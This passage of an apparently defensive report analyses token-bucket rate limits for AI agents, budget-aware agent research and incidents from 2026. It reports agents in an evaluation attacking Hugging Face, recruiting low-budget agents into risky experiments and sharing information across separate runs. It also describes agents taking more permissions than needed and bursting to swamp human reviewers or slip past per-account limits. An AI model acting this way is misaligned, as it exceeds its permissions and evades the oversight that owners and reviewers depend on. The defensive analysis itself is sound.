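*Agent libOS* (2026) instead counts each action against the agent that takes it and all of that agent's ancestors. Helpers can then draw on whatever the family has left, whereas under a split, one helper cannot use another's unused share. However, one busy helper can use up everything. The software must also update several balances for each action. It reserves the maximum possible use before the action starts, which avoids the double spending that Khan found.

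Splitting a token bucket takes more care than splitting a fixed total. The helpers' capacities must add up to no more than b, and their refill rates to no more than r, or the family's bound will exceed b + rt. The credits a new helper starts with must also come out of the parent's balance. Otherwise, an agent could keep starting and discarding helpers with full buckets, getting a new burst from each one without waiting for a refill.

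An organisation-level limit covers only the accounts that the provider recognises as belonging to one organisation. Any limit per account gives people a reason to open several, and if the provider cannot connect them, the fleet bound applies again, with n now the number of accounts. Anthropic may start new organisations on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises them automatically as the organisation builds up a history. This makes a new account less useful for a sudden burst, but someone can still open accounts early, use them modestly and wait for the limits to rise.

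## How AI agents behave when their budgets are limited

An agent may burst because its allowance built up while its user slept, or because it chose to wait. Researchers know a good deal about how agents spend a fixed budget, but almost nothing about whether an agent would choose to save an allowance that refills.

### Fixed totals and refilling allowances

In most studies of budgets, an agent gets a fixed total for one task, such as 100 web searches. The agent can save some searches for later in the task, but it gains nothing by waiting, because banking only works with an allowance that refills.

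Banking also takes more planning. Suppose a bucket holds 60 credits, starts full and refills at one credit a minute. Every job takes one credit. The agent has 60 small jobs worth $1 each that it can do now. In half an hour, 60 large jobs worth $10 each will arrive and expire immediately.

| Plan | Small jobs done | Large jobs done | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the small jobs now | 60 | 30 | $360 |
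| Do 30 small jobs, then wait | 30 | 60 | $630 |
| Wait from the start | 0 | 60 | $600 |

To find the best plan, the agent has to know the bucket's refill rate and capacity and expect the large jobs. Saving credits is not enough by itself. An agent that waits from the start earns $30 less than it could, because it loses the 30 credits that arrive after its bucket is full.

No published experiment appears to give an AI agent this kind of choice. The closest work is a proposal by Parkinson and colleagues to charge an agent for every minute it holds extra permissions, take the charge from a budget that refills continuously, and show the agent the price of each option. They have not tested the scheme, and they write that whether a model would use the prices reliably "remains an empirical question".

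### Pacing by the surrounding software

Agents work under refilling limits every day, but the model often has no role in pacing its requests. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2026) says that when a provider refuses a request, the software that sent it typically waits and tries again. The model isn't running during the wait, and its input doesn't have to mention the delay.

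*HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between a group of agents and the model provider. The program pauses the agents when the provider's count of remaining requests runs low. After an error, or when responses become too slow, it also halves the number of requests it allows at once, then raises the number gradually as responses speed up.

Mortezaagha and Rahgozar built a scheduler that plans workflows in advance. Each workflow has 15 to 40 tasks, some of which depend on others, and the scheduler can use five models with different speeds, prices and skills. It chooses a model and a start time for each task so that no 60-second period exceeds the limits on requests and tokens. In a simulation of 20 workflows, run three times each, it finished about 99 seconds (45%) sooner on average and cost 11% less than a standard method that gives each ready task to whichever available model can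 finish it first.

In a simulation, runs finished about 25 seconds sooner when the software calculated the plan once than when it recalculated the plan after failures, new tasks and large timing errors. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar trace most of the gap to runs that had gone over budget, where the new plan moved work to a free model that could handle only one task at a time. The simulation used measured speeds for the four cloud models, but its prices and failure rates were illustrative.

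Software of this kind makes an agent's traffic harder to interpret. A scheduler may cause a quiet minute followed by a burst, so this pattern is weak evidence that the model chose to wait.

### How much of a budget agents use

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents hard research questions and two tools, one for searching the web and one for reading a page. Each tool had its own budget, and a run ended when the agent answered or used up either one. In some runs, after each tool result, the agent also saw how many calls it had used and how many it had left. The table shows averages per question for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of questions called BrowseComp.

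| Display | Budget per tool | Searches | Pages read | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| No | 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
| No | 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
| Yes | 10 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |

Without the display, the agent made almost as many searches with a budget of 30 as with a budget of 100. It tended to stop early because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. Only 0.8% of the questions needed more than 50 calls.

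With the display, the agent was about as accurate on a budget of 10 as it was on a budget of 100 without it, and it cost 31% less to run. But when the budget was 10 in both cases, adding the display made the agent spend 31% more and read nearly twice as many pages. Without the display, it seems to have overlooked useful calls it could still make.

When Liu and colleagues tested three models on three collections of questions with a budget of 100, the display raised accuracy modestly in every case, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. Repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp varied by about 1.2 points either way. The display also included advice on how to spend budgets of different sizes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the numbers from that of the advice.

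Newer models differ widely in what they do with extra steps. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which reports from other agents contradict the evidence on screen. The agent had to establish the facts, often correct the problem, and finish properly, for example by releasing a shared lock. Reference solutions averaged about ten steps, and the standard limit was 20.

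Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 took about ten steps and rarely reached the limit, and their success rates rose by less than two percentage points when Lai and colleagues doubled it. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 12.8% of tasks with 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60. The extra steps also reduced its cost per solved task by 21%. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash hit the 20-step limit on 89.2% of tasks, mostly because it kept repeating tool calls. When it used more reasoning before each step, its success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%.

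GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the main comparison, at 28.7%. It averaged 26.1 steps, so it must have had a higher limit than the models that stopped at 20. It reached that limit on only 1% of tasks and often stopped on its own with work unfinished. An owner who looks only at step counts could therefore mistake an agent that gives up early for an efficient one, or a loop for useful exploration.

### Predicting what a task will need

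To save part of a budget for later, an agent has to estimate how much it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that required several searches, repairing real software, and running a warehouse for 24 simulated weeks.

The researchers recorded each model attempting the tasks without a budget limit, then replayed each recording to the same model one turn at a time. At every turn, the model had to either estimate a range for the tokens, money or other resources it still needed or report that it could not finish within a given budget.

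All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it on all four kinds of task, and the weaker models were more optimistic. Skill at a task correlated only weakly with skill at estimating its cost (about 0.35). Opus 4.7 solved the most search questions (75.8%), but the true cost of its successful runs fell within its estimated range only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1%, and its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time.

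The models' predictions of their own resource use were sometimes only as accurate as simple arithmetic. If an agent has spent $3,000 in the first three of 12 turns, at a constant rate it would spend another $9,000 in the remaining nine. In the warehouse task, the models usually beat this rule when predicting their use of storage space, but often did not when predicting money.

Lin and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates for the puzzles. Training on example answers raised its accuracy at judging whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted ranges for the budget it would need improved less, containing the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after the model was trained on the examples and then rewarded for good estimates. When trained with rewards alone, the model either called every task impossible or gave answers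 in an invalid format.

The same two-stage training worked better on the warehouse task, where 78.5% of the ranges contained the true cost. But models that learned to estimate on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when given another.

*BAGEN* does not show whether the models would have spent differently under a limit, because they made their estimates from recordings of runs without one.

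### Training agents to keep to a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use less of a resource when their budget for it is smaller. They used two small versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the main test, AppWorld, the agent handles a user's requests in simulated apps by writing short blocks of code. Each agent had a budget for one resource, either steps (one per block of code), tokens or API calls, and saw its total and remaining budget at every turn.

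Seeing these numbers was not enough to keep agents within budget, as Heng also found with teams of agents. Within a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of tasks and the 4-billion-parameter model completed 19%. Ordinary training, which rewarded success regardless of how many steps it took, helped somewhat, but agents still often exceeded their budgets.

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training methods. Four of them reward the agent as follows:

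- Gate pays 1 for a success within budget and nothing for any other result.
- Gate-Neg also deducts 1 for any overspending.
- Sigmoid-Gate makes a deduction that grows with the excess.
- Dual combines a deduction that grows with the excess and a fixed charge for going over. The fixed charge rises if the agent overspends too often, and the table uses its maximum.

| Result of the run | Gate | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate | Dual |
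|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success, 50% over budget | 0 | −1 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Failure, 50% over budget | 0 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.75 |
| Average gap to the best method, in percentage points | 3.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The last row shows the agents' shortfall in tasks completed within budget, compared with the best method at each budget. The stronger methods improved both success and compliance, including at budgets the agents had not encountered in training. The improvement carried over to harder tasks with unfamiliar apps and to a separate test of personal assistants.

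Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most reliably, but they completed fewer tasks. Its reward scheme may explain both results. Suppose an agent is close to its limit and will overspend unless its next step succeeds. Stopping gives it a reward of 0. Trying cannot lower its reward under Gate, but under Gate-Neg the expected reward for trying is above 0 only if the chance of success is above one half.

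Another method cut off training runs at the limit. It did worse, by an average of 7.6 points, than Gate, which let runs continue past the limit for no reward. Cutting off the runs removed everything the agent did after the limit, so it could not learn from mistakes it made there.

Most of these comparisons use a single training run per method. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one of the weaker methods, its results at medium budgets differed by around ten points between runs. The small differences between Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual are therefore weak evidence that any one of them is better than the others.

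The agents with step budgets also learned to make more API calls in each step. The 9-billion-parameter models trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The model trained on success alone made about one call per step, although it received the same advice to combine calls. An owner who limits steps may therefore get an agent that stays within the limit by combining calls. Under a budget for API calls, where combining them does not reduce the count, the number of calls the agents made depended mostly on the difficulty of the task and changed little with the budget.

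No method kept every run within budget. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

### Controllers that hold a reserve

A separate program can decide when an agent uses its budget, without changing the model itself. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that chooses between short and long reasoning before each of an agent's steps. In two of the five groups of tests, the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 steps. Short reasoning could use up to 128 tokens and long reasoning up to 1,024. If every step uses its full allowance, an agent that takes all 20 steps can use long reasoning on at most six of them.

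The researchers trained the controller on pairs of runs. They copied an agent partway through a task and let both copies finish, one with short reasoning at that step and one with long. Otherwise the two copies followed the same rules. The researchers then compared the quality of the results and the total work each copy had done, since careful reasoning early on can prevent repairs later. From these pairs, the controller learned to calculate a score:

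```
score = Q + 0.05*G - p1*O - p2*H
```

Q is the predicted gain in quality from long reasoning, and G is the predicted saving in total work. O compares the extra tokens with the remaining budget, scaled by the share of steps left. H measures how far the budget would then fall short of covering short reasoning at every later step. The values of p1 and p2 come from training. The controller chooses long reasoning if the score is zero or higher.

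With 8,192 tokens and 20 steps left, O is about 0.10 and H is zero. With 2,048 tokens and 10 steps left, O rises to 0.39 and H to 0.016. Long reasoning therefore needs a larger predicted benefit when less of the budget is left.

| Test | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory questions, key-value store | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory questions, vector store | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
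| Memory questions, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

On the last three tests, PORA beat constant long reasoning by only one or two tasks. Its advantage there was mainly that it used fewer resources, with about half as many tokens on the programming problems and 31% fewer requests in mathematics. The clearest gain in accuracy was on the vector store, where accuracy depended on the prices. When Yan and colleagues halved both prices, which made the controller use its reserve more freely, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 72.9%. When they doubled both, it fell to 76.1%.

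Yan and colleagues fitted some of the controllers on two dozen pairs or fewer, and each kind of task needs its own controller. With other models, the differences between the three policies were smaller.

*SeqRoute* (2026) tested a similar idea with a router that sends each query in a session to either a small model or a larger, more expensive one, with a single budget for the whole session. The trained router chose the large model more often when more budget remained. After five decisions it had 41.6% of its budget left, compared with 34.5% for a router that had only learned to imitate earlier choices. When a version of the router was not given the remaining budget, its choices did not vary with it.

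### Near the end of a budget

Agents that underestimate the work ahead also recognise failure late. In runs that eventually failed, the models Lin and colleagues tested still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their judgment changed sharply only in the last 20% of the budget.

Even so, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had stopped each run at the model's first warning that its task was impossible.

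| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong warnings in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The last column gives the share of estimates in successful runs that wrongly called the task impossible. Stopping on these warnings would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This stopping rule saved the most on the warehouse and software tasks and almost nothing on the search questions, because those runs were too short.

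The rule can produce large savings even when models detect failure late, because it needs only one warning. A model with an independent 20% chance of giving a warning at each turn has a 67% chance of giving at least one within five turns.

How an agent should use the last of its budget depends on how useful the leftover tokens would be later. In PORA, O and H both fall to zero at the final step because there are no later steps to save tokens for. The controller then chooses long reasoning whenever the expected benefit is above zero. But if a token bucket is not yet full, unused credits remain available for later tasks, so a controller with PORA's rule would use too many at the end of each task.

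METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, coordinating agents sought out others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that put those agents' own tasks at risk. An agent with little budget left has less to lose by taking such a risk, so a shrinking budget does not necessarily make an agent more cautious.

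### Ability and inclination

These experiments are better evidence of agents' abilities than of their inclinations. The display in Liu and colleagues' study included an instruction to make the best use of resources, and the prompts in Lamb and colleagues' study included instructions to plan spending and stay within budget. Agents might not budget without such instructions. The benchmark records of agent fleets are also inconclusive about agents' inclinations. Single agents rarely burst in those records, but the tasks gave them no reason to wait.

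The evidence that agents could bank their allowance is also weak on timing, the skill banking would need most. Some of Lai and colleagues' tasks required agents to time their actions around a deadline or an expiring hold, and the models failed 83% to 97% of those checks. A refilling allowance is a different problem, but an agent that loses track of a deadline may also lose track of when its bucket will be full.

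AI agents may save little of their budgets by default. Parkinson and colleagues point out that, unlike a person, a planning model "has no inherent reason to conserve its budget". They cite a study of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more permissions than they needed in over 30% of cases. The agents apparently lost nothing by taking the extra permissions, which suggests that models do not reliably hold back when taking more has no downside for them.

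Training with Lamb and colleagues' four rewards would not give an agent a reason to bank, because a success earns a reward of 1 however much of its budget the agent has used, and the next task brings a new budget. Some of their other methods penalise spending within the budget, but the agent still cannot carry its savings forward. If developers trained agents on long series of tasks with one refilling allowance, an agent that saved credits for the most valuable tasks would earn more reward, so training could produce banking even if nobody had intended it.

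A researcher could use the $1 and $10 jobs to test an agent's ability to bank credits separately from its inclination to do so. To test ability, the researcher would describe both batches and the bucket to an agent and ask it to earn as much as possible. To test inclination, they would give another agent the same facts without mentioning earnings or saving. If that agent still held back 30 credits for the large jobs, it would have banked them by choice. The test would have to run without a scheduler between the agent and the limiter, because a scheduler might cause the wait.

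## When a cap limits what an agent can do, and when it only changes the timing

A token bucket never rules out a task because of its size, since the bucket keeps refilling. It only limits how soon the agent can finish, and a small task may not be delayed at all. The effect on harm is harder to judge, because some harm depends on how many actions the agent takes and some on how close together they are.

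### The completion-time test

Suppose a task takes W actions and the agent starts with a full bucket. At most b + rt actions can pass in the first t seconds, so the agent cannot finish until b + rt reaches W. Rearranging gives the shortest possible time:

```
time >= (W - b) / r
```

If W is no larger than b, the bucket causes no delay, and the task takes W/p, the time set by the agent's own speed. A larger task takes at least W/p or (W − b)/r, whichever is longer. These two times are equal when W is pb/(p − r), the size of a full-speed burst. Tasks between b and that size can also run at full speed, because more credits arrive while the agent works.

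The table uses the earlier example, with r at one action a second and p at ten a second.

| Task | No limit | b = 60 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 actions | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 49 seconds |
| 600 actions | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 actions | 17 minutes | 2 h 46 min | 2 h 47 min |

The larger bucket doesn't slow the shortest task, while the smaller one makes it take ten times as long. For the longest task, the bucket's capacity changes the time by only a minute, and the refill rate slows the agent roughly tenfold with either bucket.

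Banking saves an agent at most b/r seconds on a task, which is the time the bucket took to fill. An agent that starts with an empty bucket needs at least W/r seconds to finish, whether it works steadily or waits and then bursts. Waiting therefore helps only if the task arrives later, like the $10 jobs in the previous section, or if the actions are worth more when they come together.

A deadline can turn a delay into a real limit. If the agent has D seconds to finish, it can succeed only if W is at most b + rD. An agent that wants to place 500 bids before an auction closes in five minutes could place only 360 with a capacity of 60, or 301 with a capacity of 1.

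A lifetime total limits the agent whether or not there is a deadline, because the agent can never finish a task that needs more than the total. A monthly budget only delays the agent if it can save its progress and resume the next month. If the progress is lost when the budget runs out, the agent has to start again each month and can never finish a task that needs more than one month's budget.

### What a cap on the total costs

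The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much a small total budget limits agents. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how frontier models' success on several collections of tasks changed as the agents used more tokens. Raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In AISI's own collection of narrow hacking tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had budgets of ten million tokens or more. AISI estimates that one longer exercise would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

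In separate work on hacking tasks, AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. For example, if a tenfold increase adds 25 points, a doubling adds about 7.5. Halving a budget of 100 million tokens would lower the success rate about as much as halving a budget of one million, while cutting a hundred times as many tokens. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and that more data could shift the curves.

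AISI also estimated the longest hacking tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that models have at least an 80% chance of completing. For the best current models, that length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a cap that barely held back an old model may hold back its successor a lot. But newer models also solve some tasks with fewer tokens, which makes the same cap less restrictive. Upgrading the model can therefore change what the agent is able to do, even if the cap stays the same.

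AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. On HealthBench, a collection of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

A cap on tokens per minute would have delayed most of these successes without preventing them. AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. Under the per-minute limits of Anthropic's Start tier, an agent could use a billion Opus 5.5 tokens in about seven hours. But at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the tier's $500 monthly cap would stop the agent halfway.

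An owner could try to get the same effect from a rate cap, but keeping an agent from using 30 million tokens in a day would require a refill rate below about 21,000 tokens a minute. An agent that sends requests of 70,000 tokens, the median on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, would then have to wait more than three minutes between steps on every task.

A cap on each run may not limit the total for the task. If the agent keeps notes in a file, a second run can continue where the first one stopped. Agents can also pass work to one another. In *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, Lorica (2026) points out that hundreds of agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face shared information across runs that were supposed to be separate.

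### Harm that adds up

An owner who wants to limit harm needs to know how much an agent can do before someone or something stops it. The reaction time, T, runs from the first harmful action to the stop, and at most b + rT actions can pass in that time. If each action does harm h and the harms add up, the most harm that can occur is:

```
exposure = (b + r*T) * h
```

A slow agent may do less, because it can take only about pT actions in that time.

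Suppose that each mistaken email costs the owner $10 and that r is again one a second.

| Reaction time | Exposure with b = 60 | Exposure with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | $950 | $360 |
| 10 minutes | $6,600 | $6,010 |
| 30 minutes 35 seconds | $18,950 | $18,360 |

The capacity and the refill contribute equally to the exposure when T is b/r, which is one minute for the larger bucket. Choosing the smaller bucket cuts the exposure by more than half if the owner can stop the agent within 35 seconds. If the owner needs half an hour, it cuts the exposure by 3%, and only a lower refill rate or a faster reaction would help much.

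The shortest time in the table comes from a real system. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a way to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every workload that runs a model in the company's research infrastructure, and the output also stops if the system itself goes down.

Those 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, but T also includes the time to notice the harm and make that decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes. If staff used all 30 minutes and the halt then took 35 seconds, the halt would account for only 2% of the time since the alert. The delayed circuit breaker in the purchasing simulation failed for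 a similar reason, because the buying was over before it acted.

Halting a model's output may not stop everything the agent has started. A script already sending emails on another machine can keep running after the model is halted, so T ends only when the last such process stops.

### Harm from one action, and harm that needs many

The exposure formula assumes that every action does about the same harm, so it helps little when a single action can do nearly all the harm, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database. A rate cap could not have prevented that first deletion, though it could have limited how many more databases the agent deleted before someone intervened.

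Other harm occurs only when many actions come close together. Suppose a booking site can handle 100 requests in any ten seconds and fails if it gets more. With b at 60 and r at one a second, an agent can send at most 70 requests in ten seconds, so it cannot overload the site by itself. Two agents with separate buckets can send 140, which is enough to overload it. In general, buckets protect a service that can handle K requests in any s seconds as long as b + rs is at most K, where b and r are the totals for all the agents using it.

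Here banking lets an agent do something it otherwise couldn't. Sending 1,440 requests over a day would barely affect the booking site, but sending the same number within a minute would take it offline.

*Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks* (Kuzmanovic and Knightly, 2003) showed that an attacker can disable a service with well-timed bursts even when the attacker's average rate is low. Under TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, a sender slows down when the network loses its data, and after heavy losses it stops for a while before trying again. Short bursts timed to coincide with these retries can keep ordinary senders from ever recovering. In one experiment over a wide-area network, the victim's throughput fell from 9.8 megabits a second to 1.2, although the attacker sent an average of only 0.9.

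The attack's effect depended on when the bursts came, and sending more data on average did not reliably make it worse. In simulations, defences designed to find and slow down aggressive senders failed to stop it. Kuzmanovic and Knightly found that making senders wait a random time before retrying helped only slightly. They concluded that the weakness would be hard to remove, because TCP needs the long pauses to cope with severe congestion. Better management of router queues can blunt such attacks. Zhang showed in *Low Rate TCP Targeted DoS Attack Disrupts Internet Routing* that, in a test network, these attacks can also break the connections that networks use to exchange routing information.

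AI agents could cause a milder version of this problem by accident. If one agent's burst makes a service refuse many other agents at once, and they all wait the same length of time before retrying, their retries will arrive together as a second burst.

### A burst in front of a reviewer

Many owners rely on people to check what an agent does. Suppose the reviewers can check c actions an hour and c is higher than r, so they can keep up on average. As with the server earlier, if the agent uses a full bucket at once, the backlog can reach b actions, and an action can wait up to b/c hours for review.

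For example, an agent issues refunds under a limit that refills at 30 an hour and holds up to 240. Reviewers work in shifts around the clock and check 40 refunds an hour. If the agent works steadily, they check each refund within a couple of minutes. If it stays idle for eight hours and then issues 240 refunds at 9:00, they do not reach the last of them until 15:00. If the agent also keeps issuing 30 an hour after the burst, the backlog shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes b/(c − r) = 240/(40 − 30) = 24 hours to clear.

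The agent accumulated credits during the eight quiet hours, but the reviewers, who had nothing to check, could not save that time for later. A limit that looks manageable on average can therefore still overwhelm them when the agent spends its credits in a burst.

If each refund has to wait for approval, some customers wait six hours for their money, and the reviewers are under pressure to approve refunds without reading them properly. If the agent pays first and the reviewers check afterwards, a fraudulent refund at the end of the burst would sit unseen in the backlog for six hours, during which the agent could pay another 180. With a capacity of ten, the wait would be at most 15 minutes, long enough for seven or eight more refunds.

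The reviewers also have to be able to check more refunds in a day than the refill rate lets the agent issue in 24 hours. One reviewer who checks 40 refunds an hour for eight hours clears 320 a day, while the agent can issue 720. The backlog could then grow by 400 a day, and a smaller bucket would not prevent it.

### Three incidents

The same cap would have worked differently in three incidents from 2026. The last column of the table gives the most actions that a single token bucket with b = 60 and r = 1 per second would have allowed in the same time.

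| Incident | Actions | Time | Average per minute | Most the bucket would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | More than 15,000 | Under 1 hour | More than 250 | 3,660 |
| Campaign against Perplexity | 48,000 | 13 minutes | 3,692 | 840 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 17,613 | 4.5 days | 2.7 | 388,020 |

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company used an accounting agent to reconcile anomalies in a ledger. The agent came across a corrupted value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. Although nobody had attacked it, the agent kept trying to correct the record, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

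Each call cost about $3.30, so the bucket in the table would have held the bill to roughly $12,000. Churchill argues for a hard ceiling that the software checks before each call, and gives the example of an agent that stops at call 200. Stopping there would have kept the bill under $700. The company would have lost nothing useful, because the remaining calls were more attempts at a repair that was not working. A quota of 20,000 calls a day, by contrast, would have allowed 15,000 calls in an hour, even though it averages only 14 a minute.

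The campaign against Perplexity, an AI search company, was much faster. Abdullahi (2026), in *Perplexity Fends Off AI-Driven Attack With 48,000 Requests in 13 Minutes*, reports that the company blocked the requests, which were aimed at credentials for cloud services. If all the requests had drawn on the same bucket, it would have let through less than 2% of them. But an outside attacker can spread requests across many accounts or addresses, and if each had its own bucket, 58 would have been enough to send all 48,000 requests in the same 13 minutes. Blocking 98% of the requests also would not necessarily prevent 98% of the harm, since an attacker looking for credentials may need to find only one.

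The attack on Hugging Face would have stayed well under the same cap. The agents were in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, which describes their actions as unintended. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) replays 17,613 actions logged over four and a half days, and the bucket would have allowed 22 times as many in that time. Hundreds of agents were in contact with one another, so a separate limit on each would have been weaker still. If 200 of them had shared the actions equally, each would have taken fewer than 90.

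According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July, mostly to explore, and 7,677 the next day, after they had found ways in. Even the busier day averaged only 5.3 actions a minute. Daily totals can hide short bursts, so the bucket might have delayed some actions by a few minutes, but it would have had little effect on what the agents had done by evening.

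A much stricter cap would have slowed the attack. With a refill rate of one action a minute and a capacity of 60, the same number of actions would have taken at least 12 days by the completion-time test, giving the defenders an extra week. But the same limit would delay legitimate work. A coding request that needs 113 tool calls would take at least 53 minutes, even if it started with a full bucket.

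The damage also probably would not have fallen in proportion to the number of actions. Lorica notes that most of the agents' attempts led nowhere, while noze describes how one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several internal systems. The exposure formula relies on a typical harm per action, which this attack did not have.

The defenders' long reaction time mattered more than the agents' rate of action. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but noze reports that the company did not give them enough priority or connect them during the attack. At their average pace, the agents would have taken about 160 actions if the defenders had cut them off after an hour. The full log was too long for people to review by hand, since one person checking an action a minute would have needed more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*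 (2026) describes using AI agents to analyse it instead. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Lorica recommends that companies measure how long they take to contain an attack after detecting it, and decide in advance which steps can happen automatically. In another intrusion that Lorica cites, attackers using AI needed less than ten hours for work that would have taken people about two weeks. A company that takes a day to revoke stolen credentials might have interrupted human attackers early on, but would have been too late to interrupt the attackers using AI.

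## Setting limits so that a burst does bounded damage

An owner can decide how many harmful actions would be tolerable, then use the exposure formula to choose a capacity and refill rate that keep the agent below that number.

### The design rule

If the owner can afford to lose N actions and needs time T to stop the agent, the limits have to satisfy:

```
b + r*T <= N,   so   b <= N - r*T
```

Suppose an agent sends email, the owner can tolerate 50 mistaken messages, and stopping the agent takes ten minutes. If the bucket refills at two credits a minute, it gains 20 credits in that time, so it may hold at most 30. The agent could then send 30 emails at once and 20 more before the owner stops it.

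A slower refill leaves room for a larger burst:

| Refill rate | Largest capacity | Emails a day at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a minute | 40 | 1,440 |
| 2 a minute | 30 | 2,880 |
| 4 a minute | 10 | 5,760 |
| 4.9 a minute | 1 | 7,056 |

At five a minute, the refill alone uses up the whole allowance of 50, and no capacity is small enough.

The owner should base the limits on the slowest likely reaction time. If nobody watches the agent for eight hours overnight, a capacity of 30 and a refill of two a minute allow 990 emails before morning. To keep the total to 50, the owner could switch at night to a capacity of two and a refill of one every ten minutes. The switch has to discard any credits above the new capacity, or the agent could start the night with a full daytime bucket. An automatic stop that works at any hour would let the owner keep the daytime limits overnight.

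The limiter also has to count usage in the same units as the loss the owner fears. According to AWS's *Service quotas in Amazon SES*, Amazon's email service counts recipients instead of messages, so an email to 40 people uses 40 units. Accounts in the service's restricted "sandbox" mode can send one email a second and 200 in 24 hours. An agent could use the whole daily quota in under three and a half minutes, so even these cautious limits allow four times the tolerable loss in the example.

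A sliding quota of 50 emails per ten minutes would meet the same target and allow a higher average of five emails a minute. But it gives less protection if the owner takes 20 minutes to stop the agent instead of ten, because it then allows 100 emails, while the bucket allows 70. A quota that resets every ten minutes would have to be 25 emails, because the agent can use one full quota just before a reset and another just after.

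### Smaller capacity, longer windows and expiry

Reducing the capacity is the simplest measure. Cutting it from 30 to 1 lowers the ten-minute exposure from 50 emails to 21 without changing the long-run rate. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a system for running agents on software projects that achieves a similar effect with fixed delays. The system waits ten seconds between agent assignments and five seconds between workflow starts, and owners cannot turn these delays off.

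A small capacity does little to limit harm that builds up slowly. If a fault goes unnoticed for a day, the smaller bucket still lets through 2,881 emails, compared with 2,910 for the larger one.

A second limit over a longer period covers that case. *The Irreversibility Budget* uses short windows to limit bursts and long windows to limit drawn-out campaigns. If the email agent also has a sliding quota of 300 emails a day, a fault that lasts all day can send at most 300, and one that lasts ten minutes can still send at most 50. The daily quota works only if the agent's legitimate work fits within it, and it does not stop a campaign that continues for weeks.

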